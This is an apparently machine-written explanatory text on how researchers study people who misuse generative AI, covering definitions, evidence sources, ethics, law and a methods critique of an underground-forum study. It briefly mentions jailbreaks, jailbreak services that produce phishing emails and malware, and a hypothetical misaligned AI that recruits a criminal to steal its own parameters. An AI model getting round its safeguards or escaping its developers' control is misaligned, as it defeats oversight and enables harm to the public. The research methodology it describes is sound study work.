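# How researchers study people who misuse generative AI

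## What misuse research tries to find out

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Most people use it for ordinary things, but some use it to defraud strangers, break into computer networks, make sexual images of people without their consent, spread covert propaganda or prepare violence. Misuse researchers try to find out how many of these people there are, how they work, what they want and what damage they do. The field borrows from criminology and computer security, and it shares criminology's long-standing problem that the people it studies do not want to be studied.

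The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, found that reports of harm from AI-generated content are rising. But most of the evidence comes from collections of individual incidents rather than studies of a whole population, so it is hard to say how much AI adds to the overall risk.

### Who counts as a misuse actor

A misuse actor is a person or group that knowingly uses a generative AI system to cause or prepare harm, or to break the law. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, also restrict misuse to deliberate use. They exclude harm that comes from a system's own faults, such as invented facts, with no discernible actor behind it. So a lawyer who unknowingly files a brief citing cases a chatbot made up is not a misuse actor. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the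 Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 reported incidents by cause. They put court filings of that kind under "hallucination" and "improper use", and reserved "malicious use" for people who set out to harm others.

A second boundary separates misuse by people from harm by AI systems that act unprompted. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw it according to who has the bad intent. In misuse, the user intends harm, while in misalignment the AI system knowingly does harm that its developer never intended. If the system does harm without realising it, they call that a mistake. The distinction doesn't depend on how much of the work the AI does. Bengio and colleagues mention an intrusion in which the attacker automated 80–90% of the effort, which is still misuse because people chose to attack and made the critical decisions. A case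 can also be mixed, as when Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own parameters.

Similar definitions of misuse can classify the same person differently. Shah and colleagues also require that the harm go against the developer's intent. Read literally, this excludes someone who uses a "nudify" app built to undress people in photographs. Marchal and colleagues count attacks on AI systems as misuse, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce what its safeguards should refuse. Most of the attacks they found were demonstrations by researchers, and this report does not count a researcher testing a safeguard as a misuse actor. People who commit fraud under threat of violence fit the definition because they know what they are doing, but a study that groups them with the bosses who threaten them will badly misrepresent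 their motives.

### Five questions

Most studies of misuse ask one or more of these:

1. How common is it?
2. How do people do it?
3. Why do they do it?
4. How much did AI add?
5. What harm followed?

The second question is the easiest to make progress on, because a few well-documented cases can establish that a method exists. Answering the first requires counting every case of misuse, including those nobody noticed.

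The fourth question is about uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with AI than the same actor would have achieved without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is an abuse report, in which an AI company describes misuse it found and stopped on its own service (here, the Claude models). Its investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But they see only what a hacker did with AI, and can't watch the same hacker do the same job without it. Experimenters can get closer to this comparison by giving one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet.

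The fourth and fifth questions are separate, though easily confused. A fraud can ruin its victim even if the chatbot contributed no more than a phrasebook would have, and a model can give a novice substantial help with an attack that then fails and hurts nobody.

Researchers use the answers to the five questions to build a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what means, how often, with what effect, and what would stop them. Shah and colleagues want threat models to describe the most plausible pathways to harm and the damage to expect from each, so that developers know which AI abilities to test for.

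### From an act to a published finding

A case of misuse passes through seven stages on its way into a study, and cases drop out at every stage. The stages are the attempt, the model's response, the use of that response, the harm, detection, recording and publication.

Tomas is an invented romance fraudster who works for himself, but his habits come from real scam operations. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from such operations, most of them trafficking survivors. Those asked about AI described pasting text into ChatGPT to polish its tone, translate it or draft the next reply to a victim.

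Tomas writes to 600 people in a year, and he starts by asking a commercial chatbot to make his Spanish warmer and better educated. The company's usage logs (its records of prompts, outputs, tool calls and account details) include that attempt, but nothing in it looks like a crime. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a network of more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as people, because no single exchange revealed the deception. For his cruder messages, Tomas uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run privately, so no company logs those attempts. If he split the work between several providers, each would have a record of only part of it. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes the same gap for hacking.

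Researchers also want to know how the model responded. When Tomas asks outright for a script to get at a widow's savings, the chatbot refuses, and he tries a jailbreak or two before giving up. Only the company can see this exchange. Researchers who start from victims or court files find the requests that worked and can't tell how many the safeguards stopped. Logs, however, can overstate how much the model helped, because a reply may not be useful. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that 88.5% of responses in its tests scored low on actionability, though the testers used only low-effort prompting.

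Tomas then copies the reply into a messaging app and either sends it or decides not to. The log ends when he copies the reply, so it doesn't show which he did. Occasionally a user returns and reveals what happened. Anthropic reports that a weapons cell in Yemen that had used Claude to develop guidance software test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. A fraudster whose message worked has no failure to diagnose, and so doesn't have that reason to return.

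Of the 600 people contacted, 40 answer at length and 5 send money. Those five losses are the part of the harm that can be measured in money. The other 595 attempts leave little trace, so a study that starts from losses has no failed attempts to compare with the successful ones.

Somebody then has to notice. One of the five victims goes to the police. The rest are ashamed, or still believe in him. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. Gressel and colleagues cite a far lower figure for arrests in romance scams of this type, with fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators ever caught. (To get that number somebody had to estimate how many perpetrators there are, so it is softer than it looks.)

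The officer who takes the complaint records the sums, the bank details and the messages, but records the use of AI only if someone thinks to ask about it. Even in cyberattacks, many investigations aren't thorough enough to establish whether AI was involved.

Publication is the last filter, and a case as ordinary as Tomas's is unlikely to get through it. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. Marchal and colleagues, who worked from media reports, warn that less noticeable harm may also get less news coverage.

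The links do not always come in this order. A company can spot Tomas at the second link and close his account before anybody loses money, while the police start with a loss and work backwards. Company records therefore contain many attempts with no known harm, and court files contain many cases of harm with no known AI use. A researcher who compares the two may be looking at different sets of people. Statisticians can correct for some of the missing cases if they can estimate the detection probability, which is the chance that a given source notices and records a given act.

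Suppose, though, that Tomas turned up everywhere. An underground forum, a site where people discuss or trade illegal methods and tools, would have 14 of his posts under two names. In them he asks which chatbot writes the best Spanish and boasts, perhaps falsely, of making $40,000 in a month. The company's log would show his four accounts, thousands of translation requests, the hours he was active and the refusals he received. It would not show what any victim lost, and it might not include his real name.

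An interviewer could learn why he began, who taught him, and how useful he thinks the chatbot was. The last answer is an opinion, and he may distort the others to look better. The court file would be the most reliable source on money, and would record one victim, a list of transfers, and the sentence he received. It might mention the chatbot briefly or not at all, since a prosecutor can prove the fraud without it.

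### Units and denominators

A study's unit of analysis is what it counts. In Tomas's case, a study could count one man, four accounts (of which, say, the company banned one), 14 posts, two forum names, five paying victims, one complaint or one conviction. Figures in different units can't be converted into one another without more information, so 100 banned accounts are not equivalent to 100 posts or 100 offenders, even when all three figures come from the same crime wave.

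A hundred banned accounts might belong to a dozen people or to a thousand, because one group can use several accounts and several people can share one. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a small Russian team that was building software for a drone swarm, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Another account, which had produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

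A hundred posts might come from a hundred people or from one persistent seller, and some of the people posting will only be curious. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages, but it focuses on the cybercrime underground and excludes serious organised crime groups and states.

A hundred offenders sounds like the quantity everybody wants. In practice it usually means a hundred people whom somebody caught.

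To turn a count into a rate, researchers need a denominator, the whole group from which the counted cases come. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts used AI for offensive tooling such as writing malware. This figure is easy to misread because Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity. It doesn't measure the share of hackers, or of Claude users, who write malware with AI.

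A single dataset can also give different correct percentages, depending on the denominator. Li and colleagues recorded malicious use in 198 of their 499 incidents, or 40%. But an incident could receive several cause codes, and malicious use made up 36% of the 557 codes assigned. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts harms from an incident database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as shares of all harm labels, not of incidents or people.

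Because surveys question a known number of people, they can estimate what share have been victims. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. That figure can't be used to count offenders, because one person with a nudify app can victimise a whole school class.

### Which source can answer which question

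The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of evidence can do when a researcher handles it well.

| Source | How common? | How? | Why? | How much did AI add? | What harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Only among those who post | Yes | Partly | Posters' opinions | Rarely |
| Usage logs | On one company's service | Yes, until the user leaves the chat | Rarely | Partly | Rarely |
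| Abuse reports | No | Yes, for chosen cases | Partly | The company's estimate | Sometimes |
| Interviews | No | Yes | Yes | The speaker's opinion | Partly |
| Surveys | Yes, if the sample is sound and people answer honestly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, from victims |
| Court files | Only among those prosecuted | Often | Partly | Rarely | Yes, for proven losses |
| Incident databases | No | Partly | Rarely | No | Yes, as reported |
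| Malware and tools left behind | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

Research has documented much about how people misuse generative AI, but its findings on how common misuse is are heavily qualified. This makes triangulation important, which means testing a claim against several sources whose errors have different causes. If forum posts, interviews with scammers and a company's logs all indicate that translation is a main use of chatbots in fraud, their agreement strengthens the claim, because a boastful poster, a forgetful interviewee and a gap in the logs are unlikely to produce the same error. Three newspaper stories that all rest on one abuse report add no evidence beyond the report itself.

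No row does well on uplift, and more rows of the same kind would not help, because they all cover only what people did with AI. Controlled experiments can compare results with and without AI, but they are less realistic. Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI agent posing as human, and compared how much the volunteers trusted each. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training who, as the researchers point out, lacked the months of practice in manipulation and the desperation of people whom a syndicate forces to work.

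## Ethical approval, legal limits and researcher safety

University researchers normally need approval from a research ethics committee (an institutional review board in the United States) before they collect data about people. The committee considers who could be hurt and whether the findings justify the risk. The usual consent procedure, in which participants read and sign a form, is hard to apply to misuse research. People who trade fraud scripts or nudified photographs won't sign a consent form, and the people in the photographs, whom a careless study could harm most, often don't use the forums where the pictures are traded.

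The standard guidance in computer security comes from Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*. They took three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 US guide to biomedical and behavioural research, and added a fourth because network research crosses borders and runs into conflicting laws:

- Respect for persons: people take part voluntarily and knowingly, and those who can't decide for themselves get protection.
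- Beneficence: researchers assess the likely harms and benefits, then reduce the harms as far as they can.
- Justice: researchers share out burdens and benefits fairly, and don't study a group merely because it is easy to reach.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers check the law, say openly what they did and answer for it.

*The Menlo Report* also proposed that ethical review should depend on whether the research could harm a human being. The main US rules, known as the Common Rule, instead protect people with whom a researcher interacts or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. A researcher who reads an open forum without posting can argue that he does neither. The report's test would still cover a woman whose picture a stranger has nudified and posted.

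### Consent on public forums

Under the US rules in force in 2012, an ethics board could waive consent if the risk to subjects was minimal, the waiver didn't harm their rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers informed people afterwards where appropriate. A later revision also requires researchers who use identifiable information to show that they need it in that form.

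Researchers can easily show that getting users' consent is impracticable. For example, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied 50,761 accounts on Dread, a forum on the anonymity network Tor, and many of them were active for less than a day. *The Menlo Report* suggests that a service provider can sometimes consent on its users' behalf, but the administrator of a fraud forum is a poor choice to protect anyone's interests and would probably warn the users.

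The minimal-risk test is harder to meet, because a forum user could go to prison if a study exposed him. The waiver therefore depends on the researchers exposing nobody. Hughes and colleagues obtained approval from a departmental ethics committee for their study of Cambridge's forum collection. They relied on British Society of Criminology guidance, which allows researchers to study publicly accessible online communities without consent, particularly when the subject is collective behaviour. That exception would apply less clearly to a study that followed one seller from forum to forum, or to a study of an invitation-only board, where members can reasonably expect that no outsider is reading.

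### Covert participation

Sundriyal and colleagues only read, without opening accounts, writing posts or contacting anyone. They followed a published framework for darknet research but don't mention approval by an ethics board. Reading alone can't show whether a product works. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which researchers gained access to jailbreak services and used them to generate phishing emails and malicious code. That is much better evidence than the sellers' advertisements, but it makes the researchers users of a criminal service.

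*The Menlo Report* accepts that research on crime often involves deception, and that ethics boards may waive both the duty to ask people for consent and the duty to tell them afterwards. One argument for not telling them is that learning researchers had deceived them might harm them more than the malicious acts under study. This argument is stronger for victims in a phishing experiment than for sellers of phishing kits, whose distress a committee would give less weight. Researchers who don't tell sellers usually do so for reasons of safety.

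Committees should be much stricter about requests and purchases than about the use of a false name. A researcher who asks a forum for a nudified picture may cause somebody to make one, which creates another victim. The request also contaminates the data, because some of the activity the study reports is then the researcher's own.

### Paying offenders and hearing their plans

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten Australians who had made or shared sexual deepfakes and fifteen who had been victims of them. With an ethics committee's approval, they recruited through a company that already had people's consent to send them research invitations, and they paid all participants a small honorarium.

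Paying offenders to take part compensates them for an hour of their time rather than rewarding the offence. *The Menlo Report* is more concerned with benefits large enough to pressure people into agreeing. A small flat fee that participants keep if they stop early mostly avoids this pressure. Fabrication is a bigger worry because participants reported their own eligibility. The lead author then checked it with them, but anyone who wanted the fee still had a reason to claim an offence. Keeping the fee small also weakens that incentive. Paying per image, tool or name would be much worse, because it would reward people for producing more of what the researchers study.

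Flynn and colleagues don't say what interviewers were supposed to do if a participant disclosed a crime he was planning. One man told them he had been tempted to put fake images of his ex-partner on pornography websites to damage her career, but hadn't done it. If he had said he still might, the interviewer would have had to weigh his confidentiality against his ex-partner's safety during the call.

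An ethics committee should settle when researchers may break confidentiality before the first interview. The consent form can promise confidentiality for past conduct but exclude serious threats to an identifiable person. Interviewers can repeat this limit aloud, keep their questions to the past, and stop a participant who begins to give names and dates. They also need a named colleague who will help decide whether to call the police. Participants who have heard the warning will say less about what they intend.

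The law sometimes requires researchers to report what they learn. People in the UK must report information that they believe might help prevent an act of terrorism. A government summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists a new duty to report child sexual abuse, and UK ethics committees need to check whether it applies to their researchers. US states have their own child abuse reporting laws, some of which apply to every adult.

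Researchers who study forums face a similar problem. For *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied 4chan and Reddit communities that share tools for making sexual images of real people. They came across posts that mentioned or targeted minors, and reported the 4chan thread to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting hotline.

### What the safeguards cost

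Most measures that protect the people in a study make the study harder for others to check. Hughes and colleagues altered every quotation, so neither readers nor investigators can find the original post with a search engine. But readers can't tell whether the rewording changed the meaning, for example by turning a joke into a boast. Medeiros and colleagues paraphrased too, and one of them confirmed that searching for the paraphrases didn't lead back to the posts. That tested privacy, but checking accuracy would require a second researcher to compare each paraphrase with its source.

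Hughes and colleagues also left the forums unnamed, so outsiders can't judge whether a forum is typical or notorious for hoaxes. Because they made no attempt to identify anyone, they can't tell when two usernames belong to one person. The romance fraudster Tomas, who had two forum names, would count as two people. They reduce these problems by pointing academics to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which licenses the data to universities for suitable projects.

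The researchers ran all automated analysis on their own machines to keep the posts away from cloud companies. This limited them to a model they could run themselves, which was poor at the finer distinctions they needed it to make. But local processing can help with verification, because another team with a data licence can run the same open-weight model years later, whereas a cloud provider may have withdrawn its version.

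Sundriyal and colleagues made nearly the opposite trade-off in their study of Dread. They name the forum and the nine communities they collected data from, so anyone can confirm that these exist. But they quote no distinctive posts, report only aggregate figures and withhold the raw data, considering requests from other researchers case by case. Readers therefore can't check from the paper alone whether the team understood a particular conversation.

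Group figures may also protect people less than they seem to. Sundriyal and colleagues single out 89 accounts, active across most stages of fraud, as a promising target for disruption. They don't name the accounts, but they publish the rule for selecting them, so anyone who scraped the same communities could probably rebuild the list. They also planned to share their aggregate findings with law enforcement contacts before publication. That is defensible given the harm fraud does, but an ethics committee should know about such plans when it decides that the risk to forum users is minimal.

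The safeguards in the Australian interviews hid participants' identities. Because the subject was the misuse of people's images, Flynn and colleagues offered only audio calls, with optional text chat. They used pseudonyms and, where possible, matched interviewers and participants by gender, because men had told male interviewers more in earlier studies. These measures probably made people franker, but they left readers with no independent evidence that a confession was true or that the images ever existed. The response rate can't be calculated either, because nobody knows how many invitations the company sent.

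### Data that somebody stole

Researchers are sometimes offered better data than they could lawfully collect. In 2012 an anonymous person took control of a vast number of poorly secured devices, used them to scan the internet and published the results. No ethics committee would have approved the scan, but the dataset was useful, and security researchers argued over whether to use it. Hacked forum databases, including private messages and email addresses, raise the same question for researchers who study AI misuse.

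The case for using stolen messages is that the theft has already happened, criminals can read the files anyway, and the messages may record sales that never appear in public. But each publication may encourage more thefts by showing that academics will use data they couldn't justify collecting themselves. A study can also expose people a second time, including victims who appear in the messages.

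*The Menlo Report* has no blanket rule for stolen datasets. It gives financial records captured by malicious software as an example of information that may still be private, so theft doesn't make private information public. It also warns that identifiable data may need review by an ethics committee even when anyone can download them. The decision to use a stolen dataset then depends on how much knowledge and harm that particular use would add. A researcher who only wants to know when a forum grew doesn't need its private messages, and Sundriyal and colleagues collected none.

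### Scraping and the law

Ethical approval doesn't make a study legal. *The Menlo Report* points out that researchers granted a waiver of consent can still be liable under privacy and trespass laws that require somebody's authorisation.

The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed it to cover people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that scraping public LinkedIn pages probably didn't violate the Act. But a lower court in the same dispute later found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited the scraping, so a researcher can comply with the hacking law and still breach a contract. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 criminalises knowingly unauthorised access, so logging in with false details is riskier than viewing an open page. UK data protection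 law also gives special protection to information about alleged offences, which is common in crime forum posts.

Medeiros and colleagues scraped a 4chan archive rather than the live site, and only for one board, because the archives of another relevant board forbade automated collection. This kept them within the terms of service but biased their 4chan sample, which covers only the part of the community whose archive allowed scraping. Collection ended when that community moved to a board whose archive was much harder to scrape.

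### Illegal sexual images

Any large collection from a nudification forum may contain images of children, and researchers can't be sure without looking. Knowingly possessing such images is a federal crime in the US. A narrow statutory defence covers a person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, so it could protect someone who found an image by accident but not someone holding a dataset of them. UK law has a "legitimate reason" defence for possession. An English court considered it in 2000, in the case of a university lecturer who said he was doing research. The judges said that courts should be sceptical of such explanations and ask whether a genuine researcher had any alternative to holding the material.

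The law on images of adults is looser. Medeiros and colleagues explain that the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 criminalises distributing synthetic intimate images without consent, and since May 2026 platforms have had to run a removal process for victims. The risk for US researchers under that Act is therefore in sharing images, perhaps as part of a dataset. The UK government's summary of its 2026 Act lists offences of making or supplying nudification tools and of "screenshotting" an intimate image without consent. Researchers should take advice before saving evidence as screenshots.

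The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This includes programs, electronic information and services, so a model file downloaded from a forum could count. There are defences for crime prevention and investigation, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, but none specifically for academic research. A person who had no cause to suspect what the file was also has a defence, but a researcher who took it from an abuse forum to study abuse would find that hard to argue.

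Collecting only text still carries some legal risk. Forum threads can include guides to creating such images, and the Act extends the existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover those guides.

A separate legal route covers the testing of image models. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for ministers to let relevant organisations possess image-generators for purposes such as testing what a model can do. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extended the proposal to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. According to a UK Parliament paper on the amendments, regulations would create the defences and protect people authorised under them. A university team would therefore need authorisation to rely on these defences.

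DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's note for police forces, explains that the Act became law on 29 April 2026 but that only some provisions took effect on 29 June. In late August the official text still marked the image-generator and guidance offences as not in force. A committee should check their status on the day it approves a study, and again if the study runs for long.

### When a court wants the data

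Courts can force researchers to hand over material they promised to keep confidential. The case that worries interviewers most is Boston College's oral history archive on the Northern Ireland conflict. Former paramilitaries gave interviews on the understanding that the tapes would stay sealed until their deaths. British police sought the tapes through the US courts, the researchers lost their challenge in 2012, and the college handed over some of the interviews.

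In the US, Certificates of Confidentiality, issued by the National Institutes of Health and other health agencies, protect identifiable research data from most court demands. Data from research funded by the National Institute of Justice is similarly protected, except for information about future crimes. In the UK, police can ask a judge for a production order, which requires researchers to hand over material, and a promise of confidentiality isn't enough by itself to prevent one.

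The surest protection is to hold as little data as possible. Flynn and colleagues removed identifying details from their transcripts, but they recorded the interviews and transcribed them with Zoom's automatic service. When participants may be admitting to a crime, transcribing locally and deleting the audio early would be safer, because a court could also seek the recording from any company that handles it. However, once the audio is deleted, researchers can no longer check the transcript against it.

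### Protecting the researchers

What researchers read can harm them. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 4chan comments, 119,418 of which had images or videos attached. They recorded whether a comment had an attachment but never viewed or stored the files, so they can't say what the attachments showed. They also took breaks from reading the text. Hughes and colleagues had access to mental health resources or debriefing sessions. Such support doesn't make a study harder to verify, but limits on exposure can, because fewer people then read the raw material and catch one another's mistakes.

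Researchers may also face retaliation. Hughes and colleagues judged the risk of harassment to be low for a study that named no forum and identified no user. The risk rises when researchers talk to offenders or publish something that costs offenders money, and a team that does either should keep personal phones, home addresses and private accounts out of the work.

### An example protocol

Suppose a university team wants to study an open forum where people trade nudified images of adults and teach each other how to make them. A cautious protocol might look like this.

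1. The team studies how members share tools and lessons, and makes no attempt to find out who they are. The case for waiving consent depends on this.
2. Before collecting anything, it takes legal advice on images, model files and written guides, and agrees a reporting route with a child-protection hotline. It shouldn't be working out the law after finding something illegal.
3. It collects text from an archive whose terms allow scraping, without logging in, and lists the boards it had to leave out. This reduces the legal risk and lets readers judge the gap.
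4. The collection program discards images, attachments and model files before saving a page, and keeps only a note that they were there. Nobody can then view, leak or unlawfully possess them.
5. Nobody posts, buys, requests an image or runs a tool from the forum, because any of these could add a victim or support a seller.
6. If a post refers to a child, the reader stops, reports the thread and follows the hotline's advice on whether to keep the text. A researcher's own guess about age is not good enough.
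7. The program replaces each username with a random code and keeps no key. The team can still count posts per account, but has no list of names to surrender. Usernames quoted inside posts need removing too.
8. Analysis takes place on an encrypted machine with a locally run model. Two people independently read a sample, with a daily time limit and regular debriefing, so that the checking doesn't all fall on one exhausted reader.
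9. The paper leaves out the names of the forum, its tools and the people in the images. A second researcher checks every paraphrase, first for meaning and then with a search engine.
10. The team publishes its code, its coding rules and a digital fingerprint of the dataset, and lets approved researchers inspect the text under licence for five years before destroying it. The fingerprint shows a later checker that nobody has altered the data, and the end date limits how long a thief or a court could obtain them.

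## Collecting and reading underground forum discussions

Underground forums are an attractive source on AI misuse because people there write for one another rather than for researchers, and every post is dated. However, the posts also include adverts, jokes and lies. Hughes and colleagues documented their study of the cybercrime underground in enough detail to show how researchers draw findings from millions of posts, and where the process can go wrong.

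### Getting access to an archive

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of forum posts, so they didn't have to scrape any forums themselves. Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton (2025) report in *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* that the archive contains more than 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages, the oldest dating from 2002. The Centre's crawler gets past logins and CAPTCHAs, copies a forum's whole history and then returns for new posts. It records where images were but doesn't download them.

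A researcher who wants the data applies to the Centre, and the researcher's university signs a legal agreement with Cambridge. By 2025 these agreements covered 473 scholars in 31 countries. They can download the raw database or search it through a website called PostCog, which filters posts by forum, date and labels such as the type of crime. (Software assigns those labels, so anyone who filters on them inherits its mistakes.)

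Getting the Centre's data under licence can be slow. Of the 44 users who answered its survey, nearly a quarter were unhappy with how long they waited for a response, and about a third had trouble setting up the data. But with a licence, a doctoral student doesn't have to build a crawler, and other teams can check a study using the same posts.

### Finding the AI discussions

Hughes and colleagues searched for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "machine learning" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write a program from plain-language instructions). If a term appeared in the name of a board (a section of a forum), they collected every thread on that board. If it appeared in a thread's title or any of its posts, they collected the whole thread, because replies often make no sense without the opening question. This gave them 808,526 threads by 10 December 2025.

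They then dropped every thread that began before November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads. Not all of these were about AI, because this step filtered only by date and words such as "model" and "prompt" have other uses. Some of the threads only welcomed new members to a forum.

The search also missed relevant threads. The terms were in English, though much of CrimeBB isn't. "AI" had to be in capitals, presumably because many other words contain those two letters, but plenty of forum users type only in lowercase. The list didn't include "deepfake", "nudify" or DeepSeek, a Chinese model that forum members recommend for its weaker safeguards. The search found threads about these only if somebody also used a listed term. Tomas, the invented romance fraudster, asked his forum which chatbot writes the best Spanish. "Chatbot" isn't on the list either, so the search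 would find his thread only if, say, a reply recommended ChatGPT.

### Sorting threads by topic

Topic modelling groups documents that use similar language, without anyone choosing the groups beforehand. Hughes and colleagues used a program called BERTopic, which works roughly like this:

1. A small language model turns each thread into a long list of numbers, so that threads on similar subjects get similar lists.
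2. A clustering program finds places where many threads sit close together and makes each one a topic. The researchers set the minimum at ten threads.
3. The program picks out the words that are typical of each topic.
4. A person reads some of the threads and names the topic.

The researchers got 122 topics and judged 11 to be about AI. Threads with no dense group nearby had no topic. An older method, latent Dirichlet allocation, would have given every thread a mixture of topics, but the researchers preferred to leave some threads unassigned rather than blur the groups.

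To estimate how many threads the model was missing, the researchers checked six boards on one site that were explicitly about AI. The model had assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads there. The charts of AI topics over time may therefore undercount discussions. No month in them has more than 100 threads, and if the model missed the same share everywhere, 100 threads would represent about 178. Nobody knows whether it did, because the check covered only one site. The trends are also uncertain, because the model is likely to miss a new subject until there are at least ten similar threads about it.

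By default, the language model in the first step processes only about the first 256 word fragments of a text. Unless researchers split up long threads, the topic assigned to a debate with hundreds of posts depends only on the title and first few posts.

### Choosing what to read

A chart of topics can't show whether people are using a tool or laughing at it, so somebody has to read the threads. Hughes and colleagues chose theirs in three ways:

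- They drew 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates.
- They drew another 300 at random, spread across the topics.
- They had a language model label all 97,895 threads and took the 2,603 that it marked as relevant to vibe coding or "vibe hacking".

Together these made 3,203 threads. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b labelled them in four days. It was instructed to choose one label for each thread: AI helping the poster overcome a barrier, AI changing how the poster works, the poster using vibe coding in some other way, vibe coding as a phenomenon, or "other" for everything else. It labelled 97.3% of the threads "other".

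The researchers read the 2,603 threads and found that roughly 80% were relevant but that the detailed labels were almost always wrong. They had checked a trial run of 100 threads and thought it acceptable. But the model gave the "barrier" and "changed practice" labels to only 350 threads in the whole collection, about one in 280, so a sample of 100 would usually include at most one thread with either label. Running the model first and then reading a few dozen threads under each label would have been a better check.

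The 80% figure also leaves out relevant threads that the model labeled "other". If just 1% of the 95,292 "other" threads were about vibe coding, the model missed about 950 relevant threads and found about 2,080.

Hughes and colleagues chose not to improve the labels by repeatedly rewording the prompt, because they couldn't have explained why one wording worked better than another. That worry is fair, but the standard answer is to label a few hundred threads by hand, adjust the prompt on half of them and report the error rate on the other half. Hughes and colleagues leave this to future studies. gpt-oss-20b is also a small model by late-2026 standards, so its failure is weak evidence about how well machine labelling could work.

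More seriously, the model's selection misrepresented the forums. Its threads were longer, more detailed and more obviously about AI than the others, and a researcher who read only those would have concluded that vibe coding was common in the underground. Other uses of AI were far more common, but they appeared only in the random samples. The model had selected threads that matched its prompt, which the researchers had written before they knew what the forums contained.

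The reading sample included every thread that the model picked, but only about 0.6% of the other threads. The model's picks made up under 3% of the collection and 81% of the sample, so any claim about what is common on the forums must be based on the 600 threads that the researchers drew at random.

### Coding and ethnography

Two researchers read the sample and analysed it using thematic coding. They attached short descriptions to passages ("asks for free access", "says the code failed"), then grouped these into broader themes. They didn't fix the themes in advance, which helped them notice things like forum members' fear of losing their day jobs. They don't report how often they agreed with each other or how many threads fell under each theme, so any claim about the main use of AI relies on the researchers' judgement.

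The study also included some ethnography, which means spending enough time around a group to understand its members in their own terms. One of the two researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours on the live sites. (The researchers say these discussions came evenly from the three samples, which held only 3,203 threads in total, so "discussions" may mean posts.) A reader who knows a forum can tell when its regulars are making fun of a solemn tutorial on AI malware that an outsider might take at face value. That reader also knows that "skid", the regulars' word for someone who runs other people's tools without understanding them, is about the worst thing they can call the tutorial's author.

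### Findings up to December 2025

Hughes and colleagues found that people used AI mainly for get-rich-quick schemes that earn very little per attempt and so depend on volume, rather than for hacking. People used chatbots to fill websites with text and collect advertising money, to write e-books on fashionable subjects, and to run social media bots. These schemes still took a lot of manual work. In one set of instructions for making e-books, the writer asks the chatbot for an outline, copies it into a document, goes back to the chatbot for each chapter, and then edits the result to sound human.

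Romance fraudsters used AI to write messages, make pictures and get fake accounts past identity checks. Some complained that AI had hurt their business, because lonely people were turning to chatbots for company and had become suspicious of anyone who seemed automated.

Skilled programmers said chatbots saved them time, mostly on ordinary code and often in their day jobs. Beginners benefited much less because they couldn't tell which part of a program had broken, and ready-made scripts were still easier to use. Forum users posted many requests for free access to chatbots advertised as built for crime, such as WormGPT, but hardly any reports of success with them. In 2024, people who said they had developed one of these chatbots admitted that it was only an "unrestricted ChatGPT".

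Hughes and colleagues also conclude that AI companies' safeguards do some good. Their best evidence is that, from late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within days. They add that the trade in nudified pictures shows that making them took some skill. But the 2023 advert they quote offered the pictures for a dollar each, so the need for skill wasn't much of a barrier to buyers.

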